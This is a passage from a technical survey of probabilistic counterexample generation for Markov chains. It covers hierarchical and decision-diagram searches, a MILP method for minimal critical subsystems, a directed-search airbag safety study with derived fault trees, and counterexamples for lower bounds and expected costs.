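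COMICS can also hide the inside of loops and reveal it on request. Jansen and colleagues extend the grouping method of Andrés and colleagues to nested loops. In the nine-state chain, s5, s6 and s7 form a component with the single entry s5. Removing s5 leaves a loop between s6 and s7. The program first replaces this inner loop, after which s6 leads to s3 with probability 4/7, to s5 with 1/7 and to s8 with 2/7. It then replaces the outer loop, so that s5 leads to s3 with probability 2/3 and to s8 with 1/3. When it has done the same everywhere, a single transition from s0 to s3 remains, with probability 11/12, which is the probability a model checker would return.

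The search for a counterexample runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the single transition, expands one or more of the hidden parts, keeps only as much of each as it needs to exceed the bound, and repeats. An engineer can choose which part to expand and stop when the counterexample is detailed enough. The hierarchy does little to make the final subsystem smaller. On a Crowds model with 18,817 states and the bound 0.2, local search with full expansion gave 319 or 347 states, depending on how many parts it expanded at a time, while local search on the original model gave 326. The benefit therefore depends on engineers being able to stop early. Jansen and colleagues believe this is often possible, but their experiments measured only sizes and numbers of steps.

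### A model with 10 quadrillion states

These searches need a complete list of the model's states and transitions. With 20 honest members and 30 sessions, Crowds has more than 10¹⁶ states, and Jansen and colleagues could not store the list even on a hard disk. A decision diagram can still store the model in compressed form.

The path search for decision diagrams by Günther, Schuster and Siegle doubles the model for each further path. Jansen and colleagues instead start from the original chain each time and copy it once. A run crosses into the second copy only when it takes a transition outside the current subsystem. Since the target counts only in the second copy, every path the search finds adds at least one new transition. Their version of local search needs no copies. It deletes the subsystem's own transitions and looks for the most probable route from the subsystem back to itself.

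Both methods add all the most probable paths of the same length at once, which saves many rounds in symmetric protocols. If the result exceeds the bound by too much, the program undoes the last step and adds paths one at a time instead.

With ten honest members and 20 sessions, the model has about 4.2 billion states. For the bound 0.4, local search found a subsystem of 28,771 states in 72 seconds, while global search found one of 167,157 states in 43 seconds. For the model with 10¹⁶ states, local search took about 50 minutes and less than a gigabyte of memory to find a subsystem of 76,007 states that reaches the target with probability 0.208, above the bound of 0.2. PRISM did not compute the total probability for this model within two hours, but the subsystem still proves the violation because the whole model's probability is at least as high.

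No engineer will read through 76,007 states, though. Jansen and colleagues suggest passing such results to a slower program that reduces them further.

### The exact method

None of these searches can show whether a smaller subsystem exists. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2012), in *Minimal Critical Subsystems for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, addressed this by writing the task of finding a smallest subsystem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

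The program first removes every state that cannot reach the target or that the chain cannot reach from the initial state. Each remaining state s has two variables. The variable x(s) is 1 if the subsystem contains s and 0 if not. The variable p(s), between 0 and 1, stands for the probability of reaching the target from s inside the subsystem. The solver minimises

−½ · p(initial state) + the sum of all x(s)

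subject to four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Applies to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| p(s) = x(s) | target states | A target counts as reached only if the subsystem contains it. |
| p(s) ≤ x(s) | all other states | A state outside the subsystem contributes nothing. |
| p(s) ≤ the average of p over the successors of s, weighted by the transition probabilities | all other states | A state cannot have a higher probability than its successors provide. |
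| p(initial state) > bound | the initial state | The subsystem breaks the bound. |

The third constraint is an inequality because an equation would fail for states outside the subsystem that have successors with positive values, since p must be 0 for every state outside it. The inequality only caps p, but that is enough, because if p exceeds the bound, so does the true probability in the subsystem.

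This reasoning requires first removing the states that cannot reach the target. In the nine-state chain, s8 returns to itself with probability 1, so its constraint would be p(s8) ≤ p(s8), and the solver could set p(s8) to 1 as if s8 were the target. Once such states are removed, every loop loses some probability unless it leads to the target, so the states in a loop cannot have positive values that depend only on each other.

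The sum of the x(s) counts the states. The term −½ · p(initial state) makes the objective smaller as p grows, so among subsystems of the same size the solver picks the one that exceeds the bound by the widest margin. The term also pushes p(initial state) up to the subsystem's true probability, which the inequalities alone would not do. It can never make an extra state worthwhile, because a state adds 1 to the objective and the term subtracts at most ½. Wimmer and colleagues say that with a factor of 1 the solver might add a state to raise the probability to 1. The gain would still be less than 1, since the smaller subsystem already has a positive probability, but the factor ½ does leave a safe margin for rounding errors.

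For the nine-state chain and the bound 0.4, the constraints apart from p(s) ≤ x(s) are:

- p3 = x3
- p0 ≤ 0.5 p1 + 0.25 p2 + 0.25 p5
- p1 ≤ 0.5 p2 + 0.5 p3
- p2 ≤ 0.5 p1 + 0.5 p4
- p4 ≤ 0.7 p1 + 0.3 p3
- p5 ≤ p6
- p6 ≤ 0.5 p3 + 0.5 p7
- p7 ≤ 0.25 p5 + 0.25 p6
- p0 > 0.4

In the optimal solution, x is 1 for s0, s1, s2 and s3 and 0 for the rest. The probabilities are p0 = 5/12, p1 = 2/3, p2 = 1/3 and p3 = 1, and the objective is 4 − 5/24, or about 3.79. Adding s4 would raise p0 to 0.75 but would also raise the objective to 4.625.

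The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which leaves an ordinary linear program that computers solve quickly. For the nine-state chain, the best fractional solution contains 0.96 of s3, 0.64 of s1, 0.4 of s0 and 0.32 of s2. These fractions add up to 2.32, so no critical subsystem can have fewer than three states. The solver then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1 in turn, solves both cases, and splits each case again in the same way. It discards any case whose lower limit is at least the size of the smallest subsystem found so far. If it runs out of time, it can still report a valid subsystem and a proven lower limit on the size of the smallest one.

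### A logical formula that was too slow

Wimmer and colleagues also wrote the problem as a formula for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical combination of equations and inequalities. The formula follows the definition of a subsystem more directly. For each state other than a target, either x and p are both 0, or x is 1 and p equals the weighted average of p over the state's successors. Most SMT solvers could not minimise, so Wimmer and colleagues' program searched for the smallest size by repeated halving. It first checked whether a critical subsystem with at most half of the states exists, then narrowed the range according to the result.

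The formula was impractical. In *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification*, Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues tested it on a Crowds model with only 396 states, whose smallest critical subsystem for the bound 0.1 has 39 states. The SMT solver Z3 needed 8,526 seconds, while the MILP solver Gurobi needed 0.09 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference to the either-or choice at each state. Settling one choice determines few others, so the SMT solver has to work through a great many cases.

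### Constraints that change nothing but the speed

A smallest subsystem never contains a useless state, but the solver may spend a long time on partial choices that include one. Wimmer and colleagues tried several kinds of extra constraints that rule out these choices early without changing the optimum.

The simplest constraints require every non-target state in the subsystem to have a successor in it, and every non-initial state to have a predecessor in it. A state does not count as its own successor or predecessor. A loop disconnected from the rest of the subsystem still satisfies these constraints, because its states are each other's successors and predecessors. Further constraints let the solver select states from a strongly connected component only if it also selects one of the component's entries and one of its exits.

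Even then, the constraints can allow an isolated loop inside a component. To exclude it, the strictest constraints give each state a number and make every chosen state except the initial one select an incoming transition from a chosen state with a lower number. Following the selected transitions backwards lowers the number at every step, so the path cannot loop and must end at the initial state. Similar constraints ensure that every chosen state leads to a target. Together, these constraints describe reachability exactly, but they need an additional variable for every transition.

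Which constraints help depends heavily on the model. For Crowds with five honest members and six sessions, the solver CPLEX used 302 seconds of processor time without extra constraints. Requiring predecessors cut this to 103 seconds, whereas the strict reachability constraints in both directions raised it to 2,108. On the leader-election ring with four processors and five identities, CPLEX found no proven optimum within 7,200 seconds without the strict constraints, but needed less than five seconds with them. Wimmer and colleagues could not always predict which combination would work best, so they suggest running several at the same time.

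### How small the subsystems are

The later experiments by Wimmer and colleagues compare the exact method with COMICS and with DiPro, a tool that builds only the part of the model that its search needs. The table gives the best result of each tool for the bound 0.1. Each run of the exact method had a one-hour limit.

| Honest members, sessions | States in the model | Smallest subsystem | Time for the exact method | COMICS | DiPro |
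|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 3,515 | 83 | 5 s | 89 | 117 |
| 5, 6 | 18,817 | 83 | 43 s | 89 | 117 |
| 5, 8 | 68,740 | 83 | 178 s | 89 | 117 |
| 12, 6 | 829,669 | between 249 and 270 | no proof within the hour | 591 | 726 |

With five honest members, the heuristics do well, and COMICS comes within six states of the optimum in under three seconds. With twelve honest members, the COMICS subsystem is more than twice as large as the best one the exact method found. The exact method had to stop before proving that result optimal. No heuristic found a smallest subsystem for any protocol in the comparison, and some returned subsystems up to eight times too large.

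The smallest subsystem has 83 states whether the model covers four, six or eight sessions, and a short calculation suggests why. If one member in six is corrupt, a sender in a crowd with five honest members is observed in a given session with probability 0.233. (Wimmer and colleagues describe 0.8 as the chance of direct delivery, but their total probabilities fit only if it is the chance of forwarding.) The probability that the sender is observed at least twice is then 0.054 over two sessions and 0.138 over three. Three sessions are therefore enough to exceed the bound of 0.1, and a counterexample need not include a fourth. This crowd meets the bound for at most two sessions, a limit that the total probabilities of 0.235, 0.427 and 0.591 for four, six and eight sessions do not show directly.

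The problem becomes harder as the bound approaches the total probability. In the model with five honest members and six sessions, whose total probability is 0.427, the exact method usually exceeded its five-hour limit for bounds of about 0.23 and above. The subsystems it had found by then were still small, though not proven minimal. For the bound 0.25, Jansen and colleagues report that it found a subsystem of 487 states and proved that at least 458 are necessary. The local search in COMICS returned 803 states, its global search 2,038, and the local search on decision diagrams 660. A heuristic search that runs out of time or memory, by contrast, leaves nothing usable, because its subsystem violates the bound only at the very end.

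The exact method also covers requirements about endless behaviour, such as "the sender is identified infinitely often". The program combines the chain with an automaton that tracks the requirement. Its targets are the sets of states that the chain never leaves and in which the requirement holds. Wimmer and colleagues tested this on Crowds. The smallest subsystem had 188 states for four sessions and 415 for six. For eight sessions, the best one found had 1,037 states, and the proven lower bound was 830. The subsystem must now contain everything that can happen after the identification, so a finite path is no longer enough. That probably includes the remaining sessions, which would explain why the size now depends on their number.

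### Why there is no fast exact algorithm

Taking the most probable paths first always gives a counterexample with the fewest paths. States can't be ranked this way, because how much a state adds to the probability of reaching the target depends on which other states the subsystem contains. In the nine-state chain, adding s4 to s0, s1 and s3 does not raise this probability, because the chain can enter s4 only from s2. If the subsystem also contains s2, adding s4 raises it substantially.

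When Wimmer and colleagues published the encoding in 2012, they conjectured that deciding whether a Markov chain has a critical subsystem with at most k states is NP-complete. Chadha and Viswanathan had proved this for Markov decision processes, but for chains only when the requirement nests one probability bound inside another. Wimmer and colleagues still listed the case of a single bound on a chain as open in their later paper. Florian Funke, Simon Jantsch and Christel Baier proved in 2020 that this case is NP-complete, even if the chain has no loops.

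A proposed subsystem is easy to check by solving a system with one equation per state. Choosing the states is harder, and no algorithm can do it efficiently for every chain unless P = NP. Individual chains can still be manageable. For the model with 68,740 states, Gurobi found an optimal subsystem and proved it optimal in three minutes.

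## An airbag controller: directed search, deadlines and fault trees

An airbag that inflates during normal driving can make the driver lose control of the car. *Safety Analysis of an Airbag System using Probabilistic FMEA and Probabilistic Counter Examples* (Aljazzar, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) studies this hazard in a system from the car-parts supplier TRW Automotive. Leader election and Crowds are published protocols that researchers use as test cases, whereas the airbag controller is an industrial design that has to meet a safety standard. It also differs from them in that a component can fail at any moment, and the requirement limits the probability of an unintended deployment within a given number of hours of driving.

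### The system and the tolerated rate

Two acceleration sensors face in opposite directions. A microcontroller reads both, compares their values and determines whether the car is in a critical crash. If so, it sends commands to two protective devices, a field-effect transistor (FET) and a firing circuit (FASIC). The FET switches the igniter's power supply, and the FASIC ignites the airbag only after receiving an arm command and then a fire command. Older systems have one microcontroller, while newer ones have two and inflate the airbag only if both detect a critical crash. Aljazzar and colleagues modelled both designs.

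The draft safety standard ISO 26262 would require that airbags inflate unintentionally at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour of driving, a tenth of the rate then allowed. Over a drive of t hours, the new rate allows a probability of unintended inflation of 1 − e^(−10⁻⁸·t), which is about 10⁻⁷ for ten hours. Both designs met the other two requirements, which concerned airbags that fail to inflate in a crash or inflate too late.

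The PRISM model has a module for each component and each connection. A sensor can deliver 1,024 values, which would make the model too large, so the researchers reduced them to four driving situations, such as normal driving and a frontal crash. Another module injects failures. It holds a variable that is 0 while everything works and changes to 3, for example, at the microcontroller's failure rate. The microcontroller can then go directly from reading the sensors to the state in which it arms the FET and the FASIC. The study covers ten such failure modes. TRW did not allow the researchers to publish the actual failure rates, so readers cannot recalculate the results.

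### Paths with a deadline

The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each state has an exit rate in addition to the usual probabilities for the next state. With an exit rate of E, the chain leaves the state within t time units with probability 1 − e^(−Et) and stays there for 1/E time units on average.

A run of such a chain includes the exact time of each step, so any single run has probability 0 and cannot serve as evidence. *Providing evidence of likely being on time* (Han and Katoen, 2007) extended path-set counterexamples to these chains. In the version in Han's thesis, an evidence is a sequence of states without the times, and its probability is the chance that the chain follows this sequence and reaches the last state before the deadline.

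Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue (2005), in *Counterexamples for Timed Probabilistic Reachability*, use a chain with three states, here called A, B and C, where C is the target. The chain starts in A, which has exit rate 3, and moves to C with probability 1/3 or to B with probability 2/3. From B, which has exit rate 5, it moves to C with probability 2/3 or back to A with probability 1/3.

The direct path A C has probability 1/3 · (1 − e^(−3t)). For the detour A B C, the calculation has to cover every moment u at which the chain might leave A, along with the chance that it then leaves B in the remaining time t − u. Integrating over u gives 4/9 · (1 − 2.5e^(−3t) + 1.5e^(−5t)). The values for several deadlines are:

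| Deadline | Path A C | Path A B C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.233 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.278 | 0.294 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.394 |
| none | 0.333 | 0.444 |

The direct path is the strongest evidence for deadlines up to about 0.53, and the detour is the strongest for longer ones. A chain without deadlines has a single ranking of its paths, but here the ranking depends on the deadline. The number of steps in a path is also a poor guide to its rank. Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue compare a path with two slow states and a path with one slow state followed by ten fast ones. The chain is equally likely to take either path, and both take one time unit on average. The path with fewer steps is more probable for short deadlines, and the other is more probable for deadlines of more than about one time unit.

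For longer paths the integrals become slow to compute and numerically unstable. Han avoids them by building a small chain from the states on the path, with every other transition leading to a trap state. The path's probability is the probability that this chain is in the path's last state at the deadline, which ordinary model checkers can compute.

They usually do so by uniformisation, which turns the chain into one with discrete steps. Every state gets the same rate q, which is at least the largest exit rate, and a state with a lower exit rate gets a transition to itself to make up the difference. In the example, q = 5 leaves B unchanged, and each step from A leads to C with probability 0.2, to B with probability 0.4 and back to A with probability 0.4. The number of steps before the deadline t follows a Poisson distribution with mean q · t. The path A C reaches C within k steps with probability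 1/3 · (1 − 0.4^k), and averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives exactly 1/3 · (1 − e^(−3t)).

The running time of uniformisation grows with q · t, which made the airbag model slow to check over long periods. Its largest version has 615,600 states and needs only 28.4 megabytes of memory. Checking whether the airbag fires in time during a crash, a matter of milliseconds, took 311 seconds, while checking for unintended deployment over ten hours took more than twelve hours. The model contains events that happen within milliseconds, so q is large. Even a component that acts a hundred times a second would produce 3.6 million steps in a ten-hour drive.

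### Listing paths when the ranking depends on the deadline

Han finds probable paths by running a k-shortest-paths search on the uniformised chain without its self-loops. Each path in that chain corresponds to exactly one sequence of states in the original. The program computes the exact probability of each path as the search finds it and stops when the total exceeds the bound.

The search ignores the deadline, so it may find paths in the wrong order. In the example it assigns 0.2 to the direct path A C and 0.4 · 2/3 = 0.267 to the detour A B C, so it lists the detour first whatever the deadline. Suppose the requirement is that the chain reaches C by time 0.4 with probability at most 0.22. The detour has probability 0.200, which does not exceed the bound, so the search continues and adds the direct path. The counterexample then has two paths, although the direct path, with probability 0.233,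 would have been enough on its own. The order also depends on q. With q = 10, the values are 0.1 for the direct path and 0.067 for the detour, so the search lists the direct path first.

Han acknowledges that the order may be wrong but writes that the method still guarantees minimal counterexamples, in which no path is superfluous. In the example, however, the detour is superfluous. As with the regular expressions for the ring, only the last path is certain to be necessary. Han and Katoen also proposed a search that takes the deadline into account. According to Han, it may find the paths in a better order but usually takes much longer.

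### Searching towards the failure

The algorithms for the ring need the whole chain in memory. However, a PRISM model is a short program, so a search can generate a state's successors when it first needs them. A search guided towards the target may finish after generating only a small part of the model. Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue applied this idea, called directed search, to probabilistic counterexamples.

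Best-first search keeps a queue of partial paths, each scored by the probability of the path so far multiplied by an estimate of the probability of the best way to complete it. At each step, the search removes the path with the highest score, extends it by each possible next transition, and adds the extended paths to the queue. It ends when the path it removes has already reached the target.

Without a deadline, that path is the most probable one as long as the estimates are never too low. Every path left in the queue has at most the same score, and no completion of it can be more probable than its score. The search must not stop when it first generates a path to the target, because a better one may still be in the queue. An estimate of 1 for every state is always safe and makes the search equivalent to Dijkstra's algorithm. With estimates closer to the true values, the search generates fewer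 states.

Good estimates require knowledge of the system. Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue tested the method on a storage system in which a controller and three hard disks share a bus. In the target states, the main disk's eight-command queue is full and the other disks are idle. If the queue holds five commands, three more have to arrive. Cubing an upper limit on the probability that one command arrives in time therefore gives an estimate that is never too low.

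For deadlines of two time units or more, their search found a path with probability 0.161, about half of the total probability, which is at most 0.330. On this path the controller sends eight commands to the main disk and the disk completes none of them, so a faster disk or a lighter load might help. A greedy search that ranked states by the estimate alone found a path with probability 0.012. Both directed searches needed much less time and memory than Dijkstra's algorithm, breadth-first search or depth-first search.

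### Directed search with a deadline

With a deadline, computing the exact probability of every partial path would be too slow. Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue replace the deadline t by a limit of N steps in the uniformised chain, where N = q · t is the average number of steps the chain takes before the deadline. In the three-state example with the deadline 0.4, the limit is two steps. The path A C reaches C within two steps with probability 0.2 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.28, and A B C does so with probability 0.267. The exact values are 0.233 and 0.200, so the approximation is too high for both paths but ranks them correctly.

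The approximation is less accurate for the storage system, where it gave 0.049 for the path whose exact probability is 0.161. For a deadline of one time unit, the total probability was 0.235, but no search found a path because none reaches a target within the average number of steps.

The score must still never be too low. To guarantee this, Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue needed an inequality that they conjectured but could not prove. For two consecutive parts of a path, the probability of completing the first within N steps, times the probability of completing the second within N steps, is at least the probability of completing both within N steps in total. This is in fact easy to prove, because a run that completes both parts within N steps in total also completes each of them within N steps.

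The more serious problem is that best-first search keeps only the best path to each state it reaches. This is safe without a deadline, because the better of two paths to a state remains better however they continue, but that may not be true with a deadline. Suppose the target in the example is a new state D, which the chain always enters from C, at rate 5, and the deadline is 0.6, which gives a limit of three steps. The detour reaches C within three steps with probability 0.373 and the direct path with 0.312, so the search keeps the detour and discards the direct path. But to reach D within three steps, the chain has to reach C within two, and the direct path is more likely to do so, with probability 0.28 against 0.267. The exact probability of reaching D by the deadline is also higher for the direct path, at 0.220 against 0.201.

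Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue overlook this case in their proof that their search is optimal. Their experiments could not reveal the problem because they compared the search with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that discards paths in the same way. Han and colleagues avoid the problem for the step limits in the ring by keeping a separate best path for each number of steps. In practice the loss may be small, as it is here. Aljazzar, Hermanns and Leue did not regard optimality as essential, since a path with high probability is useful even if it is not the best.

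### XBF, K⁎ and DiPro

Husain Aljazzar and Stefan Leue introduced extended best-first search (XBF) in *Extended directed search for probabilistic timed reachability* (2006). XBF continues after reaching a target and collects a connected part of the model instead of a list of paths. When the total probability of the paths inside this part exceeds the bound, the search stops and returns that part as a critical subsystem. The rest of the model need not be in memory.

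An engineer who wants individual paths can use K⁎, which Aljazzar and Leue (2011) developed from Eppstein's algorithm for k shortest paths. Eppstein's algorithm describes each path by the points at which it departs from a best path to the target, and stores these departures in a separate graph. It needs the complete model to build that graph, whereas K⁎ builds it from the states generated so far. K⁎ reads paths from this graph and generates more states when the next path might lie outside the explored part. It can use the same kind of estimates as best-first search.

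DiPro, a tool from Aljazzar and Leue's group at the University of Konstanz, implements these searches on top of PRISM for discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains. In 2014, Ábrahám and colleagues listed it and COMICS as the only publicly available tools for probabilistic counterexamples. Aljazzar and Leue (2010) write in *Directed explicit state-space search in the generation of counterexamples* that the method scales well because it generates states only when necessary, and that its counterexamples tend to be small and include the paths that contribute most to the violation. But directed search does not guarantee a small result, and in the comparison on Crowds, DiPro's subsystems were larger than those of COMICS.

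### The least reliable part was not the main problem

For the airbag system with one microcontroller, whether the design stays within the strict rate for unintended deployment depends on which failures the model includes and how long the drive is:

| Failures in the model | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | met | violated | violated |
| Power supply | met | violated | violated |
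| FET and FASIC | met | met | met |
| Microcontroller, FET and FASIC | met | violated | violated |

The safety standards considered only single failures, but Aljazzar and colleagues added combinations because automated analysis can handle them with little extra effort. The violations were slight with single failures and clear when all three components could fail. The design with two microcontrollers met the requirement in every case.

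The researchers used XBF to generate a counterexample for the last row of the table. The model had 6,618 states, and the search took about 50 minutes. They do not report how many of those states the search generated or how long listing all the paths would have taken, so the airbag study does not show how much time directed search saved.

In the counterexample, microcontroller failures contribute most of the probability of an unintended deployment, even though the FASIC is the least reliable component in the system. If a switch in the FASIC closes by mistake, the airbag normally stays safe because the FET still cuts off the power. But a faulty microcontroller can send commands to both devices, so one failure defeats both protections. Making the microcontroller more reliable therefore helps more than improving the FASIC.

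The researchers drew the explored states as a graph instead of reading the paths one by one. Each failure state is a diamond whose size is proportional to the probability of reaching it. They zoomed in on the largest diamonds to see which failure had occurred on the way to each.

The counterexample's contribution is debatable. The table already points to the microcontroller, because FET and FASIC failures alone do not violate the requirement but adding microcontroller failures does. The counterexample also shows how the probability divides among the components, without a separate calculation for each combination. TRW was already using a second microcontroller, so the result confirmed a repair that engineers had chosen by other means.

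Aljazzar and colleagues also conclude from the counterexample that runs in which several components fail contribute little, and that analysts can therefore leave them out to keep their models small. This is plausible for components that rarely fail. But XBF stops once it exceeds the bound, so the absence of such runs from its result proves only that the bound is violated even without them.

### From 738 paths to five branches

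Safety engineers are used to fault trees, in which the hazard is at the top, component failures, called basic events, are at the bottom, and gates connect them. An OR gate stands for a failure that any one of its inputs causes, an AND gate for one that needs all of its inputs, and a priority-AND gate for one that needs them all in a particular order. Engineers normally draw these trees by hand and may overlook a cause. *From Probabilistic Counterexamples via Causality to Fault Trees* (Kuntz, Leitner-Fischer and Leue, 2011) describes how to derive them automatically from path-set counterexamples.

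A path lists everything that happened before the hazard, whether it mattered or not, so the program needs a test for causes. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that A causes B if B would not have happened without A. This test gives wrong answers when several events are jointly responsible or when one event prevents another from taking effect. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl refined it, and Kuntz and colleagues use their definition. A set of events is a cause of the hazard if:

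- both the events and the hazard occur in the actual run;
- changing these events, possibly together with events outside the causal process, prevents the hazard;
- changing only the events outside the causal process does not prevent it;
- no smaller set of events meets the other conditions.

Kuntz and colleagues add the condition that the order of events is part of the cause if rearranging them prevents the hazard. In their railway crossing example, the train and a car may collide if both enter the crossing after the gate has closed and reopened. Nobody is in danger if the gate closes, the train passes, the gate opens and the car crosses, in that order. The same four events occur in both runs, so a test that ignores order cannot distinguish them.

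The program applies these conditions by comparing all hazardous paths and keeping those whose events do not include every event of another hazardous path. If any event were removed from one of the remaining paths, the events left would not lead to the hazard, so the path passes Lewis's test.

The program then looks for harmless runs that contain all the events of a remaining path in the same order, along with additional events. If it finds one, the absence of those additional events is also part of the cause. In the crossing example, a run in which the gate closes again before the train arrives is harmless, so the cause becomes "the gate closes, opens and does not close again, and then the train and the car arrive".

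To check the order, the program searches the remaining paths for one with the same events in a different sequence. If it finds none, it treats the order as part of the cause and uses a priority-AND gate. Finally, it assigns each hazardous path's probability to the cause it contains. A path that contains several causes gets its own branch, so the program counts its probability only once. The probability at the top of the tree is the sum of the branches' probabilities.

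DiPro found 738 paths to an unintended airbag deployment, and the resulting fault tree has five branches. One is a short circuit inside the FASIC, which bypasses the FET and is the only single event in the tree that inflates the airbag. In another, the FET gets stuck in the "on" position and then the FASIC does too. Computing the paths took about 19 minutes for the shortest of three mission times and 21 minutes for one a hundred times longer. Computing the tree took less than two seconds in each case.

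*QuantUM* (2011) describes a tool that builds on this method. Engineers draw the system in UML, a standard notation for software designs, and the tool translates the drawing, so they do not have to write a PRISM model. For the airbag, the tool also reduced 738 paths to five.

### How far the causes can be trusted

The method of Kuntz and colleagues needs every path that leads to the hazard, as well as the harmless runs. If the search stopped once the paths it had found exceeded the probability bound, the program could miss a cause or treat an event as necessary when the hazard can occur without it. The method therefore gives up the main advantage of directed search, which is stopping early. The time to compute the fault tree grows with the cube of the number of paths, but generating the paths was the slow part in these experiments.

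The trees also contain events that are not causes. Finding the exact causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition is NP-complete even if every variable has only two values, so the program keeps all events in the causal process, including those that only pass the effect on. Kuntz and colleagues argue that this loses no causes and that the intermediate events help the reader see how a failure spreads. The program also treats every event in the model as a possible cause and has no category for background conditions.

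In the 2009 model, a microcontroller failure alone can cause an unintended deployment, yet the tree has only the short circuit as a single cause. The extra events may explain this apparent contradiction, because a tree that also lists the commands to the FET and the FASIC would show the microcontroller failure as one of several events under an AND gate. An engineer looking for single points of failure could then overlook the component that matters most according to the earlier study.

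The tree also shows causes in the model, which may differ from the car. In the tree, a stuck FET and a stuck FASIC inflate the airbag only if the FET fails first. The 2009 study describes the FASIC's closed switches as harmless while the FET is off, which suggests that the airbag would inflate once both had failed, whichever failed first. The order could be a property of the hardware that the description omits, or it could result from how the modeller wrote the FASIC's transitions. An engineer would have to check this before relying on the order in a redesign. The definition of a cause is also unsettled, and *Actual causality in fault trees*, a 2026 paper, addresses this question for fault trees in general.

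## A lossy channel: lower bounds, expected cost and nested requirements

The counterexamples so far all refute an upper limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. Engineers also require that something good happens often enough, that a task costs little on average, or that a system keeps working forever. A Markov chain with three states can violate all of these requirements. It models a sender transmitting a message over an unreliable channel. Each attempt delivers the message with probability 0.90, breaks the channel permanently with probability 0.02, and fails harmlessly with probability 0.08, after which the sender tries again. The states are sending, delivered and broken, and the chain never leaves the last two.

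### Showing that success is too rare

Suppose the sender must deliver the message with probability at least 0.98. The probability x of delivery satisfies x = 0.9 + 0.08x, so x = 45/46, or about 0.978, which is slightly too low.

An incomplete list of successful runs cannot show this. The run that delivers at the first attempt has probability 0.9, but it has the same probability in a better channel that breaks with probability 0.01 and retries with probability 0.09, and that channel meets the requirement. Adding more successful runs brings the total closer to 0.978, but a total below 0.98 proves a violation only if the list is complete.

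The evidence has to come from the runs that fail, because the sender delivers with probability at least 0.98 exactly when it fails to deliver with probability at most 0.02. In this model, failing to deliver means that the channel breaks. The most probable path to the broken state has probability 0.02, which equals the new bound but does not exceed it, so one path is not enough. The next path, with one retry before the break, adds 0.08 · 0.02 = 0.0016. Together the two paths have probability 0.0216 and form a smallest counterexample. The sending and broken states, with the retry loop, form a critical subsystem, in which the channel breaks with probability 1/46, or about 0.0217.

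In other models, a run may fail to deliver without ending in a single broken state. Suppose that a faulty channel alternates for ever between resetting and waiting. Han and colleagues give a translation that covers such runs. It works for any requirement to reach a target with probability at least p, including those that forbid certain states on the way:

1. Make the target states and the forbidden states absorbing.
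2. Find the bottom components, which are the strongly connected components that the chain never leaves once it has entered.
3. Mark the forbidden states and every bottom component that contains no target.
4. Require that the chain reaches a marked state with probability at most 1 − p.

A finite chain ends up in some bottom component with probability 1, so the marked states account for all the missing probability. A finite path into the resetting and waiting loop is enough to show failure, because the chain cannot leave that loop. The retry loop is unmarked because the chain leaves it with probability 1.

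Jansen (2015), in *Counterexamples in Probabilistic Verification*, and Ábrahám and colleagues abbreviate the translation by equating reaching a target with probability more than p with reaching a non-target state with probability at most 1 − p. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the sender starts in a non-target state and so reaches one with probability 1. The correct equivalent is that the chain never reaches a target with probability less than 1 − p, which brings back the difficulty with strict bounds.

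A limit on the number of steps requires a different translation, because a run can miss the deadline without being trapped. The sender delivers within two attempts with probability 0.9 + 0.08 · 0.9 = 0.972, so a requirement of at least 0.98 fails. Han and colleagues then look for paths of exactly two steps that end without delivery. The channel may have broken at the first attempt (0.02) or at the second (0.0016), or the sender may still be trying (0.0064). The smallest counterexample consists of the break at the first attempt and the run that is still trying, which could still deliver but has missed the deadline.

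### Bounds of exactly 0 or 1

If the sender must deliver with probability 1, the path from sending to broken refutes the requirement alone, however small its probability, as long as it is positive. Han and colleagues therefore treat such requirements as questions about the graph of the chain. A chain reaches its target with probability 1 exactly when the target is reachable from every state the chain can visit before reaching it. A path that leads, without passing through the target, to a state from which the target is unreachable is therefore a counterexample, and an ordinary graph search finds it.

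This differs from requiring that every run delivers. If the channel never broke and each attempt failed with probability 0.1, one possible run would retry forever. That run has probability 0, so the sender would still deliver with probability 1.

The requirement that delivery has a positive probability fails only if no path leads to the delivered state. The evidence for this has to be the set of all reachable states rather than a path, and that set does not include the delivered state.

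### Too many attempts on average

Now suppose the sender may make at most 1.05 attempts on average before the message arrives or the channel breaks. The true average is 1/0.92, or about 1.087. Every run makes a first attempt and 8% of runs make a second, so the first two attempts contribute 1.08 to the average, which is enough to prove the violation without counting later attempts.

*Counterexamples for Expected Rewards*, by Quatmann, Jansen and colleagues, extends critical subsystems to such requirements. Each state has a cost, which is added to a running total when the chain leaves that state, and the expected cost is the average total on reaching a target. (The literature uses "reward" and "cost" for the same quantity.) In the paper's example, a sender makes up to three attempts, each of which loses the message with probability 0.2. The average number of attempts is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24,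 and the requirement is that it stays below 1.2. The subsystem that keeps only the first two attempts has an average of exactly 1.2, which is enough to refute the requirement.

For expected costs, transitions to omitted states lead to a new target state, as if the run had finished at no further cost, whereas for probability bounds they lead to a dead end. Quatmann and colleagues make this change because, by the usual convention, the expected cost is infinite if the chain can miss the target. With dead ends, a subsystem that left anything out would usually have infinite cost and appear to violate every bound. The change is sound because costs are never negative, so the omitted states could only have added to the total.

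The same convention makes the choice of target important. If only delivery counts as reaching the target, the average number of attempts in the lossy channel is infinite because one run in 46 never delivers, even though a broken channel makes no further attempts. The counterexample is then the path to the broken state.

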